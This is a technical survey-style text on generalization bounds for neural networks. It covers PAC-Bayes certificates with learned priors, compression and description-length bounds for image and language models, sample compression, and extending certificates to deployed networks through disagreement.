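The union bound sums a failure probability over every model, which is impossible for a continuum of weights. In this proof, the change of measure holds with certainty for every Q, and only the fourth step has a failure probability, which applies to a single number.

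### A worked example

If KL(Q‖P) = 5,000, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(2√60,000/0.05) ≈ 9.2, and the right-hand side of the theorem is 5,009.2/60,000 ≈ 0.0835. The divergence accounts for nearly all of it, and lowering δ to 0.001 would hardly change the result.

With zero training error, the square-root form gives a bound of √(0.0835/2) ≈ 0.20. The KL form gives the largest p with kl(0‖p) ≤ 0.0835. Since kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), this is 1 − e^(−0.0835) ≈ 0.08. The square-root form is loose here for the same reason that Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare errors.

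Inversion has no closed formula when training error is above zero, so researchers have sought closed-form bounds tighter than the square-root bound. In the formulas here, c is the right-hand side of the theorem and q is the training error. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) uses (√(q + c/2) + √(c/2))². *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) proves the bound q + c + √(2qc). The table compares the forms for c = 0.0835.

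| Form | Training error 0% | Training error 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 20.4% | 23.4% |
| Quadratic (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | 8.3% | 18.4% |
| Numerical inversion | 8.0% | 15.4% |

For a finished predictor there is no reason to use anything but the inversion. The closed forms matter during training.

### The first useful bounds for large networks

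Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks in 2001, but their networks had two hidden units. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed what were, to their knowledge, the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

They used MNIST with 55,000 training images and simplified the task to two classes, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9. They first trained each network in the ordinary way, then adjusted the mean and standard deviation of every weight for another 200,000 steps to minimise training error plus the square-root complexity term.

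The prior was a normal distribution centred at the network's random initial weights. This is valid because those weights do not depend on the data, and it makes the divergence smaller because a trained network stays closer to them than to zero. The prior's variance was picked afterwards from a list fixed in advance. A union bound over that list adds roughly 12 to a numerator of 5,000 or more.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, randomised network | KL | Bound |
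|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The first network's divergence of 5,144 is about 0.011 per weight, equivalent to moving each mean by 0.15 prior standard deviations. For random labels the divergence was about 40 times as large. The PAC-Bayes term therefore distinguishes the two tasks, which no complexity term for the whole class of networks can do.

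These bounds are valid and non-vacuous. But Dziugaite and Roy note that upper bounds computed from held-out images were consistently around 3%, so the PAC-Bayes bounds are about five to seven times too high to serve as estimates of test error. They also do not rank the networks correctly, since the three-layer network had the lowest randomised test error but the second-highest bound of the six networks trained on true labels.

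### Training on the bound with a learned prior

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues brought the bound much closer to the test error, mainly by learning the prior from part of the training data.

1. Train an ordinary network on part of the training set, 50% for MNIST and 50% or 70% for CIFAR-10. Centre the prior on its weights, with the same standard deviation everywhere. The network overfits easily at this stage, so they use dropout, which randomly switches units off during training.
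2. Start the posterior at the prior and train its means and standard deviations on the whole training set, with a PAC-Bayes bound as the objective. Each step draws one random set of weights and follows the gradient from there. Zero-one loss has no useful gradient, so a smooth loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, takes its place.
3. Estimate the classification error of the randomised network on the examples that the prior has not seen. The exact figure is an average over infinitely many networks, so they draw 150,000 networks from Q and add a margin for the sampling.
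4. Put this error and the KL divergence into the theorem and invert. The certificate holds with probability 96.5%, since they allow 2.5% for an unlucky data sample and 1% for unlucky draws of the weights.

The third step requires 4.5 billion predictions for one certificate, because it tests 150,000 networks on 30,000 images. At a measured error of 1.2%, this gives a sampling margin of about 0.1 percentage points. With only 1,000 networks, the margin would be 1.5 points, which is more than the measured error.

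The table shows some of the results. "Prior error" is the test error of the network at the centre of the prior, and the last two columns are for the randomised network.

| Task and network | Prior | Training objective | Prior error | KL/n | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | random weights | quadratic | 94.8% | 0.1039 | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 50% of data | quadratic | 1.0% | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
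| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% of data | square root | 25.2% | 0.0035 | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% of data | λ form | 25.2% | 0.0611 | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% of data | square root | 14.9% | 0.0003 | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The λ form is another relaxation of the theorem, in which an adjustable number λ sets the balance between training error and divergence. On MNIST, learning the prior cut the certificate from 21.7% to 1.6%. On CIFAR-10, the largest network's certificate was within two points of its test error, and ordinary training on nearly all the data gave a test error of 14.1%.

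These certificates may be slightly too low. The published columns fit the formula only if n is the size of the full training set (60,000 examples for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10), but the theorem requires n to be the number of examples not used to learn the prior. With that smaller n, the best certificates would be about 1.6% to 1.7% on MNIST and 17.0% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10.

We can also reduce the weight of the KL term during training without invalidating the guarantee, as long as the final certificate includes the full divergence. With a random prior on MNIST, shrinking the term at least a thousandfold in the quadratic objective lowered the randomised network's test error from 5.1% to about 3%, but raised the certificate from 21.7% to 28.2%.

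Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificate to choose settings such as the learning rate, so they needed no validation set. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, networks with lower certificates generally had lower test error. Picking the best of many runs with different priors strictly requires one more union bound, which for 1,000 runs would raise the MNIST certificate by about 0.1 points.

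### Why a prior may come from data

The proof uses the independence of prior and sample only in the third step, where it swaps two averages. If we split the training set into two parts, S₁ and S₂, and build the prior from S₁ alone, the examples in S₂ are still independent draws that had no influence on the prior. The theorem therefore holds on S₂, with n equal to the size of S₂. The posterior may depend on both parts, because the theorem covers every Q at once.

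The bound could fail completely if the prior depended on the examples used to compute the bound. We could train a network to memorise random labels, then centre both the prior and the posterior on its weights with almost no noise. The divergence would be zero and the training error close to zero, so the formula would give an upper bound on the error near 0% for a predictor that does no better than chance on new examples.

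The split reduces n but can also greatly reduce the divergence. In the worked example, halving the sample to 30,000 while cutting the divergence from 5,000 to 50 lowers the bound at zero training error from 8% to 0.2%. But when Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed such priors in 2007, they found that giving up part of the data did not always help.

### A train-test split in disguise

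García-Pérez and colleagues exclude learned priors from their study because, they argue, on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 the method amounts to a more complicated train-test split. They cite the CIFAR-10 results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, where the posterior hardly moves from the prior and predicts no better than the prior does.

The published results support this objection. For the 15-layer network, the total divergence was at most about 17, spread over about 13 million weights, and the test error was 14.9% for the prior and 14.8% for the posterior. The network learned nearly everything from the 70% of the data used to train the prior, while the other 30% served as a test set. The objection also applies to easier tasks such as MNIST, where the prior and posterior both had a test error of 1.0%.

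A plain held-out bound would have done better. The network at the centre of the prior never trained on the remaining 15,000 examples. If its error on them matched its test error of 14.9%, the KL bound for a fixed model would put its true error at no more than 15.7% with the same confidence, a full percentage point below the PAC-Bayes certificate. This bound would also apply to an ordinary network without random weights.

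Unlike a model tested on held-out data, the posterior can still learn from the certifying examples. With the λ form, the 9-layer network's posterior reduced the prior's error from 25.2% to 23.1%, but the divergence also rose, and the certificate was 37.3%. A held-out bound on the prior alone would have been about 25.9%. In these experiments, the certificate was close to the test error only when the posterior learned almost nothing from the certifying data.

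Certificates are much weaker without a learned prior. García-Pérez and colleagues centred the prior on random weights and certified an error of 31.5% on ten-class MNIST. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported 31.6% five years earlier, with the same kind of prior and the same hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, the best certificate from García-Pérez and colleagues was 73.8%, for a four-layer network with 9,946 weights, compared with 90% for random guessing. For larger networks, the complexity term outweighed any gain in accuracy, so training on the bound left the posterior at the prior. They describe this as the framework's main problem, since the penalty grows with the number of weights even if the network's effective complexity does not.

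### Schemes that reuse the data

Zakaria Mhammedi and colleagues offered a partial remedy in 2019. They trained a reference model h* on S₁ and split the posterior's error in two:

true error of Q = (true error of Q − true error of h*) + true error of h*.

If Q and h* make mostly the same mistakes, their losses differ on few examples. The difference therefore has low variance, and an inequality that takes variance into account gives a tight bound on it. The second part, the loss of h*, needs only a bound for one fixed model, without a KL term. But both bounds use only S₂, so S₁ contributes nothing to the confidence.

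Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, change this decomposition so that S₁ counts as well. They replace h* with the prior itself and multiply its error by a factor γ, usually below 1:

true error of Q = (true error of Q − γ × true error of P) + γ × true error of P.

The last term is the error of a randomised predictor, so a PAC-Bayes bound applies to it too. P is a posterior relative to an earlier prior P₀ chosen without any data, so it may depend on the sample. We can therefore use all the data, S₁ and S₂ together, to bound the error of P, with the divergence KL(P‖P₀). We still use only S₂ to bound the bracketed difference, with the divergence KL(Q‖P). The factor γ must not depend on S₂, or the estimate of the difference would be biased.

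The same step can be repeated. With four portions of data, we build a chain of four distributions, each from one more portion than the last. With γ = ½ throughout, the bound on the first distribution has a weight of 1/8 in the final sum, so a weak first bound of 40% adds only 5 percentage points. The later terms have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and the last term uses only the last portion of data.

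Wu and colleagues report that this procedure significantly outperforms the earlier methods. It partly meets the objection, because it uses most portions of the data both to train one distribution and to certify that distribution or an earlier one. The first distribution in the chain still has to stay near a prior that contains no information about the task. The bound on that first distribution may be vacuous for a deep network, but its weight in the sum is small.

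### The certified network and the network in use

Every certificate in this section so far covers a network that redraws its weights for each prediction. In practice, people use fixed weights, usually those of the ordinary trained network or the mean of the posterior. The fixed network often does better. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the ordinary network with one layer of 600 units had a test error of 1.8%, against 3.4% for the randomised one, though on CIFAR-10 the 15-layer network had a test error of 14.8% with both the mean weights and weights sampled from the posterior. The theorem bounds only the average error over Q, which can be low even if the error at the mean is high, so a bound for a fixed network needs a further argument.

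Weight noise can also make the certified network much worse than the network in use. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, added normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 67%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each image according to the training images most similar to it in the network's last hidden layer, still reached 84% under the same noise. They suggest that the final layer is the fragile part, and that this is partly why bounds on noisy weights are loose.

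Göring and colleagues certify the fixed network without a distribution over weights. They train further copies of it, each without one fifth of the data, and measure a nearest-neighbour classifier's error on the missing fifth. They add the rates of disagreement between the classifier, the copy and the final network, each with a margin. They also list a 2026 result by Mathieu Bazinet, Valentina Zantedeschi and Pascal Germain, who use a separately trained surrogate, and a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who build the prior from code length. Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network on CIFAR-10 when García-Pérez and colleagues claimed to be the first to do so.

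| CIFAR-10 certificate | What it covers | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-Pérez and colleagues, 2025 | Randomised network, random prior | not reported | 73.8% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Compressed network | not reported | 58.2% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, 2026 | Fixed ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020 | Randomised 15-layer network, learned prior | 14.8% | 16.7% |
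| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | Fixed ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | Fixed ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Göring and colleagues also certify an error of at most 2.6% for a ResNet-18 on MNIST, though Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certify a lower error for their randomised network. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the certified error is 44.6% and the test error is 19.4%. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on features from DINOv2, a large image model already trained by others, they certify 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet. These last two certificates are valid only if the training of DINOv2 did not involve the images used to compute them.

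Göring and colleagues' certificates all use labelled examples that the measured classifier did not see in training, and none contains a KL divergence between weight distributions. They are also still well above the upper bound that a test set gives for a network trained from scratch. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a test error of 4.3% on 10,000 images gives an upper bound of 4.8% at δ = 0.05, while the certificate is 12.4%.

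## Complexity as description length: compressing the model or the data

Unlike most PAC-Bayes certificates, which apply to networks with random weights, description-length bounds certify a single fixed network, provided it can be encoded in very few bits. They are Occam's razor bounds in which the length of a model's code determines its share of the confidence parameter.

### From a code to a complexity term

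A code turns each model into a string of bits. We choose the code before seeing the data, and make sure that no string is the beginning of another, so that a decoder can tell where each one ends. Now suppose we produce bits by tossing a fair coin. A particular string of b bits comes up with probability 2^(−b), and two strings of the code can never come up together, because neither begins the other. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and we may use them as the shares. Since ln(1/2^(−b)) = b·ln 2, with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

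true error ≤ training error + √( (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where b is the model's own length in bits.

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a complexity term of 0.1 requires b·ln 2 to be at most about 997, so the model must fit in about 1,440 bits (180 bytes, or two lines of plain text). For a term of 0.05, it must fit in about 360 bits.

An ordinary file does not mark its own end, so the bound must also count the bits needed to specify the file's length. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) allows any length up to 2^72 bits, which adds 72 bits. Later papers instead add 2·ln b to the numerator for a file of b bits, which is equivalent to about 21 bits when b is 1,440. The best possible code would describe each model by the shortest program that prints it. The length of that program, called the Kolmogorov complexity, cannot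 be computed, but any actual code gives an upper limit on it, and the bound remains valid when that limit is used instead.

The description length of a model that fits the labels depends on whether they are true or random, whereas the complexity of a whole class does not. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, so a typical random labelling takes about 166,000 bits to describe. A model that reproduces the labelling from the images is a description of it, so it needs about as many bits. The complexity term is then at least 1.07 and the bound is vacuous. A model that fits true labels can be much shorter, because true labels depend on the images in a regular way.

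### The first compression bounds

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, considered a trained network f and a simpler model g with q parameters, each of which can take r values. If the outputs of g and f differ by at most γ on every training example, then with high probability the true error of g is at most

(share of training examples on which f has a margin below γ) + constant × √( q·ln r / n ).

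Writing down g takes q·log₂ r bits, so this is again a description-length bound.

To build g, they replaced each layer's weight matrix with a short list of numbers. Each number measures how closely the matrix lines up with one random matrix of +1s and −1s, and the decoder rebuilds the layer by adding up the random matrices, weighted by these numbers. The random matrices add nothing to the description length because they do not depend on the data. The rebuilt layer only approximates the original, but in trained networks the errors shrank as they passed through later layers, so a crude approximation was often good enough.

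In a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, one layer with 2.4 million weights had about 23,000 effective parameters. An earlier layer had about 3.5 million, nearly six times its number of weights. The seven layers that Arora and colleagues list have about 4.2 million effective parameters in total, against 50,000 training images. The bound is therefore vacuous even before including constants, depth and logarithmic factors, but it is many orders of magnitude below the norm-based bounds they compared it with.

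Zhou and colleagues compressed networks with standard tools and measured the size of the resulting files. On MNIST, they removed all but 1.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and rounded each remaining weight to one of 16 values. They also subtracted bits for the network's tolerance to noise, since a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with noisy weights does not count the bits needed to specify their exact values. The effective size was 6.23 KB (1 KB is 8,192 bits here), which gave a bound of 46% on the error.

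Zhou and colleagues compressed a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images to 350 KB and obtained an error bound of 96.5%, compared with 99.9% error for random guessing. The noisy network's training error was 35%. The square-root formula would have given a bound of 123%, and theirs is below 100% only because they used a sharper version of the PAC-Bayes theorem, close to the KL form. They called their bounds far from tight, and estimated that a network of about 30 KB with good training accuracy would give a tight one.

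### Training a network to be short

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) went further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* by training networks in a form that already has a short description.

1. **Train in a small random subspace.** Start from random weights θ₀ and fix a random matrix P with one row per weight and only d columns. Train d numbers w, and set the network's weights to θ₀ + Pw. The decoder can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so we pay only for w.
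2. **Round the numbers.** Replace each entry of w with one of L levels. Training continues during this step and adjusts the levels as well as the entries, so that the network adapts to the rounding.
3. **Encode them.** Arithmetic coding spends fewer bits on common levels than on rare ones. It needs about d × H bits, where H is the entropy of the levels (the average number of bits per entry under the best code). The L levels and their frequencies add L × (16 + log₂ d) bits, with log₂ d rounded up.
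4. **Pay for every choice.** Whoever tries several values of d, L or the learning rate and keeps the best must include that choice in the description. One option out of 1,000 costs about 10 bits.

For example, with d = 500, five levels and an entropy of 2 bits per entry, the entries take 1,002 bits and the levels take 125. Choosing d from 1,000 options and the learning rate from four adds 12 bits, and encoding the length of the file adds about 20. The total is about 1,160 bits, which gives a complexity term of 9.0 percentage points with 50,000 examples.

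The next table gives the results at δ = 0.05. The training errors are approximate because we calculated them from the size and the bound, using the KL form of the PAC-Bayes theorem.

| Dataset | Compressed size | Implied training error | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 4% | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.8 KB | 16% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 32% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 63% | 94.6% |
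| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 73% | 93.5% |

These were the best bounds to date from priors that use no data. The method also did much better than pruning, which left a 57.8 KB model for CIFAR-10 and gave a bound of 100%.

The small sizes reduce accuracy. A larger d lowers training error but lengthens the file, and on CIFAR-10 the sum of training error and the complexity term is lowest for a network that misclassifies about a third of its training images. On ImageNet the bound improved on that of Zhou and colleagues by three points, but the training error of the certified network roughly doubled, from 35% to 73%.

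Starting from weights trained on another dataset lowers the bound, since the file then has to describe only the change in the weights. Using ImageNet weights as θ₀ lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The guarantee still holds as long as the earlier training did not involve the CIFAR-10 images. Training θ₀ on part of CIFAR-10 itself brought the bound to 16.6%, but the compressed update then contained almost nothing, so this was again effectively a train-test split.

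The bounds rank some choices correctly. On CIFAR-10, they are lower for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones of the same size, and the order reverses when the pixels are shuffled, which removes the structure that convolutions exploit. The bounds rank model size incorrectly, because they are lower for smaller networks although larger ones usually have lower true error.

### Language models

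A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is usually −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of log₂ 50,257 = 15.62 bits per token.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) had to solve three problems to obtain a bound for language models. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so they are not independent examples. The loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The models are also much larger than image classifiers.

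They made the document the unit of data. The loss on a document is its average loss per token, and n is the number of documents. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's prediction with uniform guessing:

p′ = (1 − α)·p + α/V,

where V is the size of the vocabulary. No token then costs more than log₂(V/α) bits. With α = 0.5 the ceiling is 16.6 bits, and even a perfect prediction costs about 1 bit. A smaller α wastes less on good predictions but widens the range of the loss, and the complexity term is proportional to that range.

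For the compression they used SubLoRA, which combines the random subspace with LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, usually to adapt a finished model. With SubLoRA, the model learns from scratch. The thin matrices start from random values, and a short vector w controls all their entries through a fixed random matrix. LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds on the share of wrong next-token guesses, and the subspace alone gave a high training loss. Combining the two gave non-vacuous bounds for models of more than 800 million weights, and larger models had better bounds.

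A document-level bound is an upper limit on the compressed, smoothed model's average loss on new documents from the same source. Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds using fixed-length sequences as the unit, and obtained limits of 12.09 bits per token on the loss and 96.17% on the rate of wrong next-token guesses. The sequences come from one fixed collection of text, so these bounds limit the loss over that whole collection but not on new text.

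Counting each document as a single example wastes most of the data, because documents are long. OpenWebText, the training collection, has over 9 billion tokens in about 8 million documents. With 8 million examples and α = 0.5, a complexity term of 5 bits allows a model of about 300 kilobytes. In a 2024 follow-up, Lotfi and others counted tokens instead. Given the text so far, the loss on the next token differs from its expected value by an amount that averages zero, and sums of such differences concentrate much like sums of independent ones. With 9 billion examples, the same complexity term allows more than 300 megabytes, enough for an ordinary model with its weights rounded to a few bits. The bound then applies to the average loss we would see if every token in the training text were redrawn after the same preceding text, so it does not cover new documents.

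### Prompts and fine-tuning updates

The description of an adapted model needs to contain only the changes made to the original. The shortest such change is a prompt, the instruction that precedes each input. Victor Akinwande and colleagues (2023) set each prompt's share of the prior to the probability that a language model gives to its text, so natural phrases add less to the complexity term than strange ones. Their bounds came within a few percentage points of the test error on large datasets.

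Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the same with 150 to 300 examples on the task of deciding whether an online comment is hate speech. They also told the language model what the prompt was for, which made sensible prompts more probable. A search that minimised the bound instead of the training error found the prompt "Is this hate speech?". It had a complexity of 17.4 nats (about 25 bits), a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. The bound is below 50% but more than four times the test error. Part of the difference comes from the formula they used, since the KL form at the same complexity gives about 31%.

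A search that optimised only training accuracy found a longer prompt, with a complexity of 83.3. Its training error was lower, at 8.7%, but its test error was higher, at 14.1%, and its bound was vacuous. The complexity term may have helped choose a better prompt, though the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlapped.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives lower limits on the accuracy of models trained by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths problems or code with tests. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so measured accuracy depends on chance in both the prompts drawn and the answers sampled. Zhu and colleagues separate the sampling randomness from the model. For each possible next token, they draw a random number from a fixed distribution,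 add it to the model's score for that token, and pick the token with the highest total. This reproduces ordinary sampling exactly. Because the noise does not depend on the model, the usual bound applies to pairs of prompt and noise.

The procedure has three stages:

1. Train a teacher, a version of the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B with a large LoRA update, by reinforcement learning.
2. Train a student to imitate the teacher token by token. Its update to each weight matrix depends on only 16 trained numbers.
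3. Round those numbers to five levels.

The bound counts only the student's final description, so the teacher can search with many weights. The teacher's update is on average 14,796 times as large as the student's. Training the student by reinforcement learning without a teacher gave bounds 15% lower on average.

Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy was 9–51% above the unadapted model's and 6–11% below the student's. With about 456,000 maths prompts, a penalty of 7 to 8 points implies an update of roughly one kilobyte. The database task had 2.5 million prompts and a smaller penalty.

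The certificate assumes that the original model did not depend on the training prompts. Some of these prompts come from public collections such as MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2021, five years before Qwen3.5. If Qwen3.5's developers trained it on those questions, the corresponding certificate is not guaranteed to hold.

### How little "non-vacuous" requires

A bound for a language model is called non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss of uniform guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for uniform guessing. A loss of 14.84 bits equals the loss from guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens instead of the full vocabulary of 50,257.

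A very crude rule would do better. It gives half of the probability to the 1,000 most common tokens and half to all the others, and spreads each half evenly. A common token takes about 11.0 bits to encode and any other token 16.6. If half of the text consists of common tokens, which is a cautious assumption for English, the average is 13.8 bits. The certificate therefore does not show that GPT-2 Small predicts better than this rule. The 96.17% upper bound on the next-token error rate is similarly weak, because a rule that always guesses "the" is right about as often as the certificate guarantees.

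Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal restrict the features a language model can use instead of compressing its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the signals inside the language model as combinations of a few features from a dictionary of 24,576. They allow the model to use only a pool of 24,399 of these features, and the complexity term accounts for the choice of pool. They fix the language model and the autoencoder beforehand, and compute the bound on 70,000 new sequences of 32 tokens.

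| Part of the bound | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Loss with the restricted features | 7.37 |
| Difference in loss between the original model and the version with the autoencoder | 0.22 |
| Allowance for inputs that need other features | 0.20 |
| Complexity term for the choice of pool | 6.96 |
| Sampling margin for the difference in loss | 0.09 |
| Total | 14.84 |

The complexity term makes up nearly half of the total, and most of it comes from a loose inequality. Choosing 24,399 features out of 24,576 is the same as choosing 177 to leave out, and the logarithm of the number of ways to do that is about 1,050. The formula instead approximates this logarithm as P·ln(em/P), where P is the pool size and m is the dictionary size, which gives about 24,600. With the exact count, the complexity term would be 1.4 bits and the bound about 9.3.

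An even simpler bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The language model did not learn from the 70,000 sequences, so they are a held-out set, and the inequality adds less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss. This would give a bound below 8 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this bound is tighter, but defend theirs as an explanation because it links the model's error to the number of features it uses.

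### Describing a model by a few training examples

We can also describe a model by the data that produced it. If a fixed procedure can rebuild the model from k of the n training examples, anyone who has the training set needs to know only which k examples to use. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced this idea, called sample compression, in 1986. A standard example is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it, so retraining on those alone gives the same boundary.

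The other n − k examples had no part in rebuilding the model, so for any one choice of k examples they act as a held-out set. But the algorithm chose those k after seeing everything, and we must allow for all C(n, k) possible choices. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use, the bound is

true error ≤ error on the other n − k examples + √( (ln C(n, k) + s) / (2(n − k)) ),

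where s is a small term for the confidence parameter and for not knowing k in advance. With 50,000 examples, s is about 20. Each selected example costs roughly 10 bits, and a complexity term of 0.1 allows about 140 examples.

Neural networks normally depend on all their training data. Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm by Dario Paccagnan, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti, turns any training method into a compression scheme. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) gives it in this form for classifiers:

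1. Start with a model that does not depend on the data, and with an empty set of selected examples.
2. Find the training example outside the set on which the current model has the highest loss.
3. If the model gives the correct class of that example a probability above one half, stop. All the remaining examples are then classified correctly.
4. Otherwise add the example to the set, train on the set, and return to step 2.

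The selected examples determine the model because running the algorithm again on them alone gives the same result. The worst example at each step of the original run ended up in the selected set, so it is also the worst among the selected examples. The second run therefore makes the same choices in the same order and ends with the same model, provided the training method has no randomness beyond a fixed seed.

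Since the model makes no mistakes on the remaining examples, the value of the bound depends only on k. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the KL form of the bound gives these values:

| Selected examples | Bound on true error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 5.5% |
| 5,000 | 30% |

Wrong labels therefore raise the bound sharply. If 10% of the labels are random errors, the algorithm has to select nearly all of those examples, close to 5,000, because a sensible model would otherwise get them wrong. The bound then rises to about 30%. Stopping early avoids selecting them all, but the formula then counts the remaining mistakes as errors. The algorithm also has to retrain after every selection. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) adapts the method to a control problem, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the value of a system's state.

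### The certified model and the model people would use

All these guarantees cover the model with the short description, which is usually worse than the one people would otherwise use. The CIFAR-10 network that Lotfi and colleagues certify gets about a third of its training images wrong, while an ordinary ResNet-18 gets about 5% of new images wrong. Pick-to-Learn certifies a network that learned from a small part of the data. Arora and colleagues pointed out that their theorem covers the compressed network and not the original. The two need to agree only on the training examples, so the original could behave quite differently on new inputs, for example if it has memorised its training set.

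Zhang and Louis argue that this also undermines the compression bounds as explanations. In their view, a bound that is tight only because it starts from a compressed network with a high training error measures the quality of the compression. They also found that the KL divergence in the complexity term barely changed as the training set grew, so the bound falls with more data mainly because the formula divides by n, whether or not the network has learned anything more.

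Lotfi and colleagues accept that they have not linked the two networks, and they do not claim that a network that is hard to compress will have a high true error. Their explanation is about the data. Networks fitted to real images have short descriptions, while networks fitted to shuffled labels do not.

The objection is weakest where people could simply use the compressed model. The students that Zhu and colleagues certify keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, so a user could accept a modest loss in return for the guarantee. The certificate does not cover the teacher. To extend it, we would have to bound how much more often the teacher is wrong than the student on new inputs, and we cannot do that from the training examples.

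## Carrying a guarantee over to the network in use

The tightest certificates so far cover randomised, compressed or partly trained networks, not the ordinary networks that people deploy. To extend a certificate to an ordinary network, we need to bound how much more often it errs on new inputs than the certified network does. We can do this without labels by comparing the two networks' answers on the same inputs.

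### Surrogate error plus disagreement

Call the network in use the target and the certified model the surrogate. When the target is wrong on an input, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two give different answers. Therefore

true error of target ≤ true error of surrogate + disagreement,

where disagreement is the share of new inputs on which the two models give different answers.

The number of disagreements between the surrogate and the target on a fresh set of unlabelled inputs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of errors on a held-out set. Inverting the binomial tail gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate. If this bound and the bound on the surrogate's error each fail with probability at most δ/2, their sum is an upper bound on the target's true error with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, suppose the surrogate's error bound is 6% and the two models disagree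 on 100 of 5,000 inputs. At δ = 0.05 the bound on the disagreement rate is about 2.4%, so the target's true error is at most about 8.4% with probability at least 95%.

The unlabelled inputs must come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, and neither model may depend on the unlabelled inputs. The target does not have to meet any other conditions, and its size and training method do not appear in the bound.

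Even if we knew the surrogate's error and the disagreement exactly, their sum would usually exceed the target's error. Sorting the inputs by which model is right gives the excess:

excess = 2 × (share where the target is right and the surrogate wrong) + (share where both are wrong but give different answers).

A surrogate much worse than the target therefore gives a poor bound. If the surrogate's error is 15% and the target's is 6%, the surrogate must be wrong on at least 9% of inputs that the target gets right. The bound then exceeds the target's error by at least 18 points, so it cannot fall below 24%.

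### Surrogates trained on part of the data

Matti Kääriäinen proved the disagreement bound in 2005 as a way to replace a randomised classifier with a fixed one. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, tested it on about thirty combinations of dataset and learning algorithm. They set δ to 0.01 and made the unlabelled set by deleting the labels from 10% of each dataset. The target classifier was trained on all the remaining labelled data.

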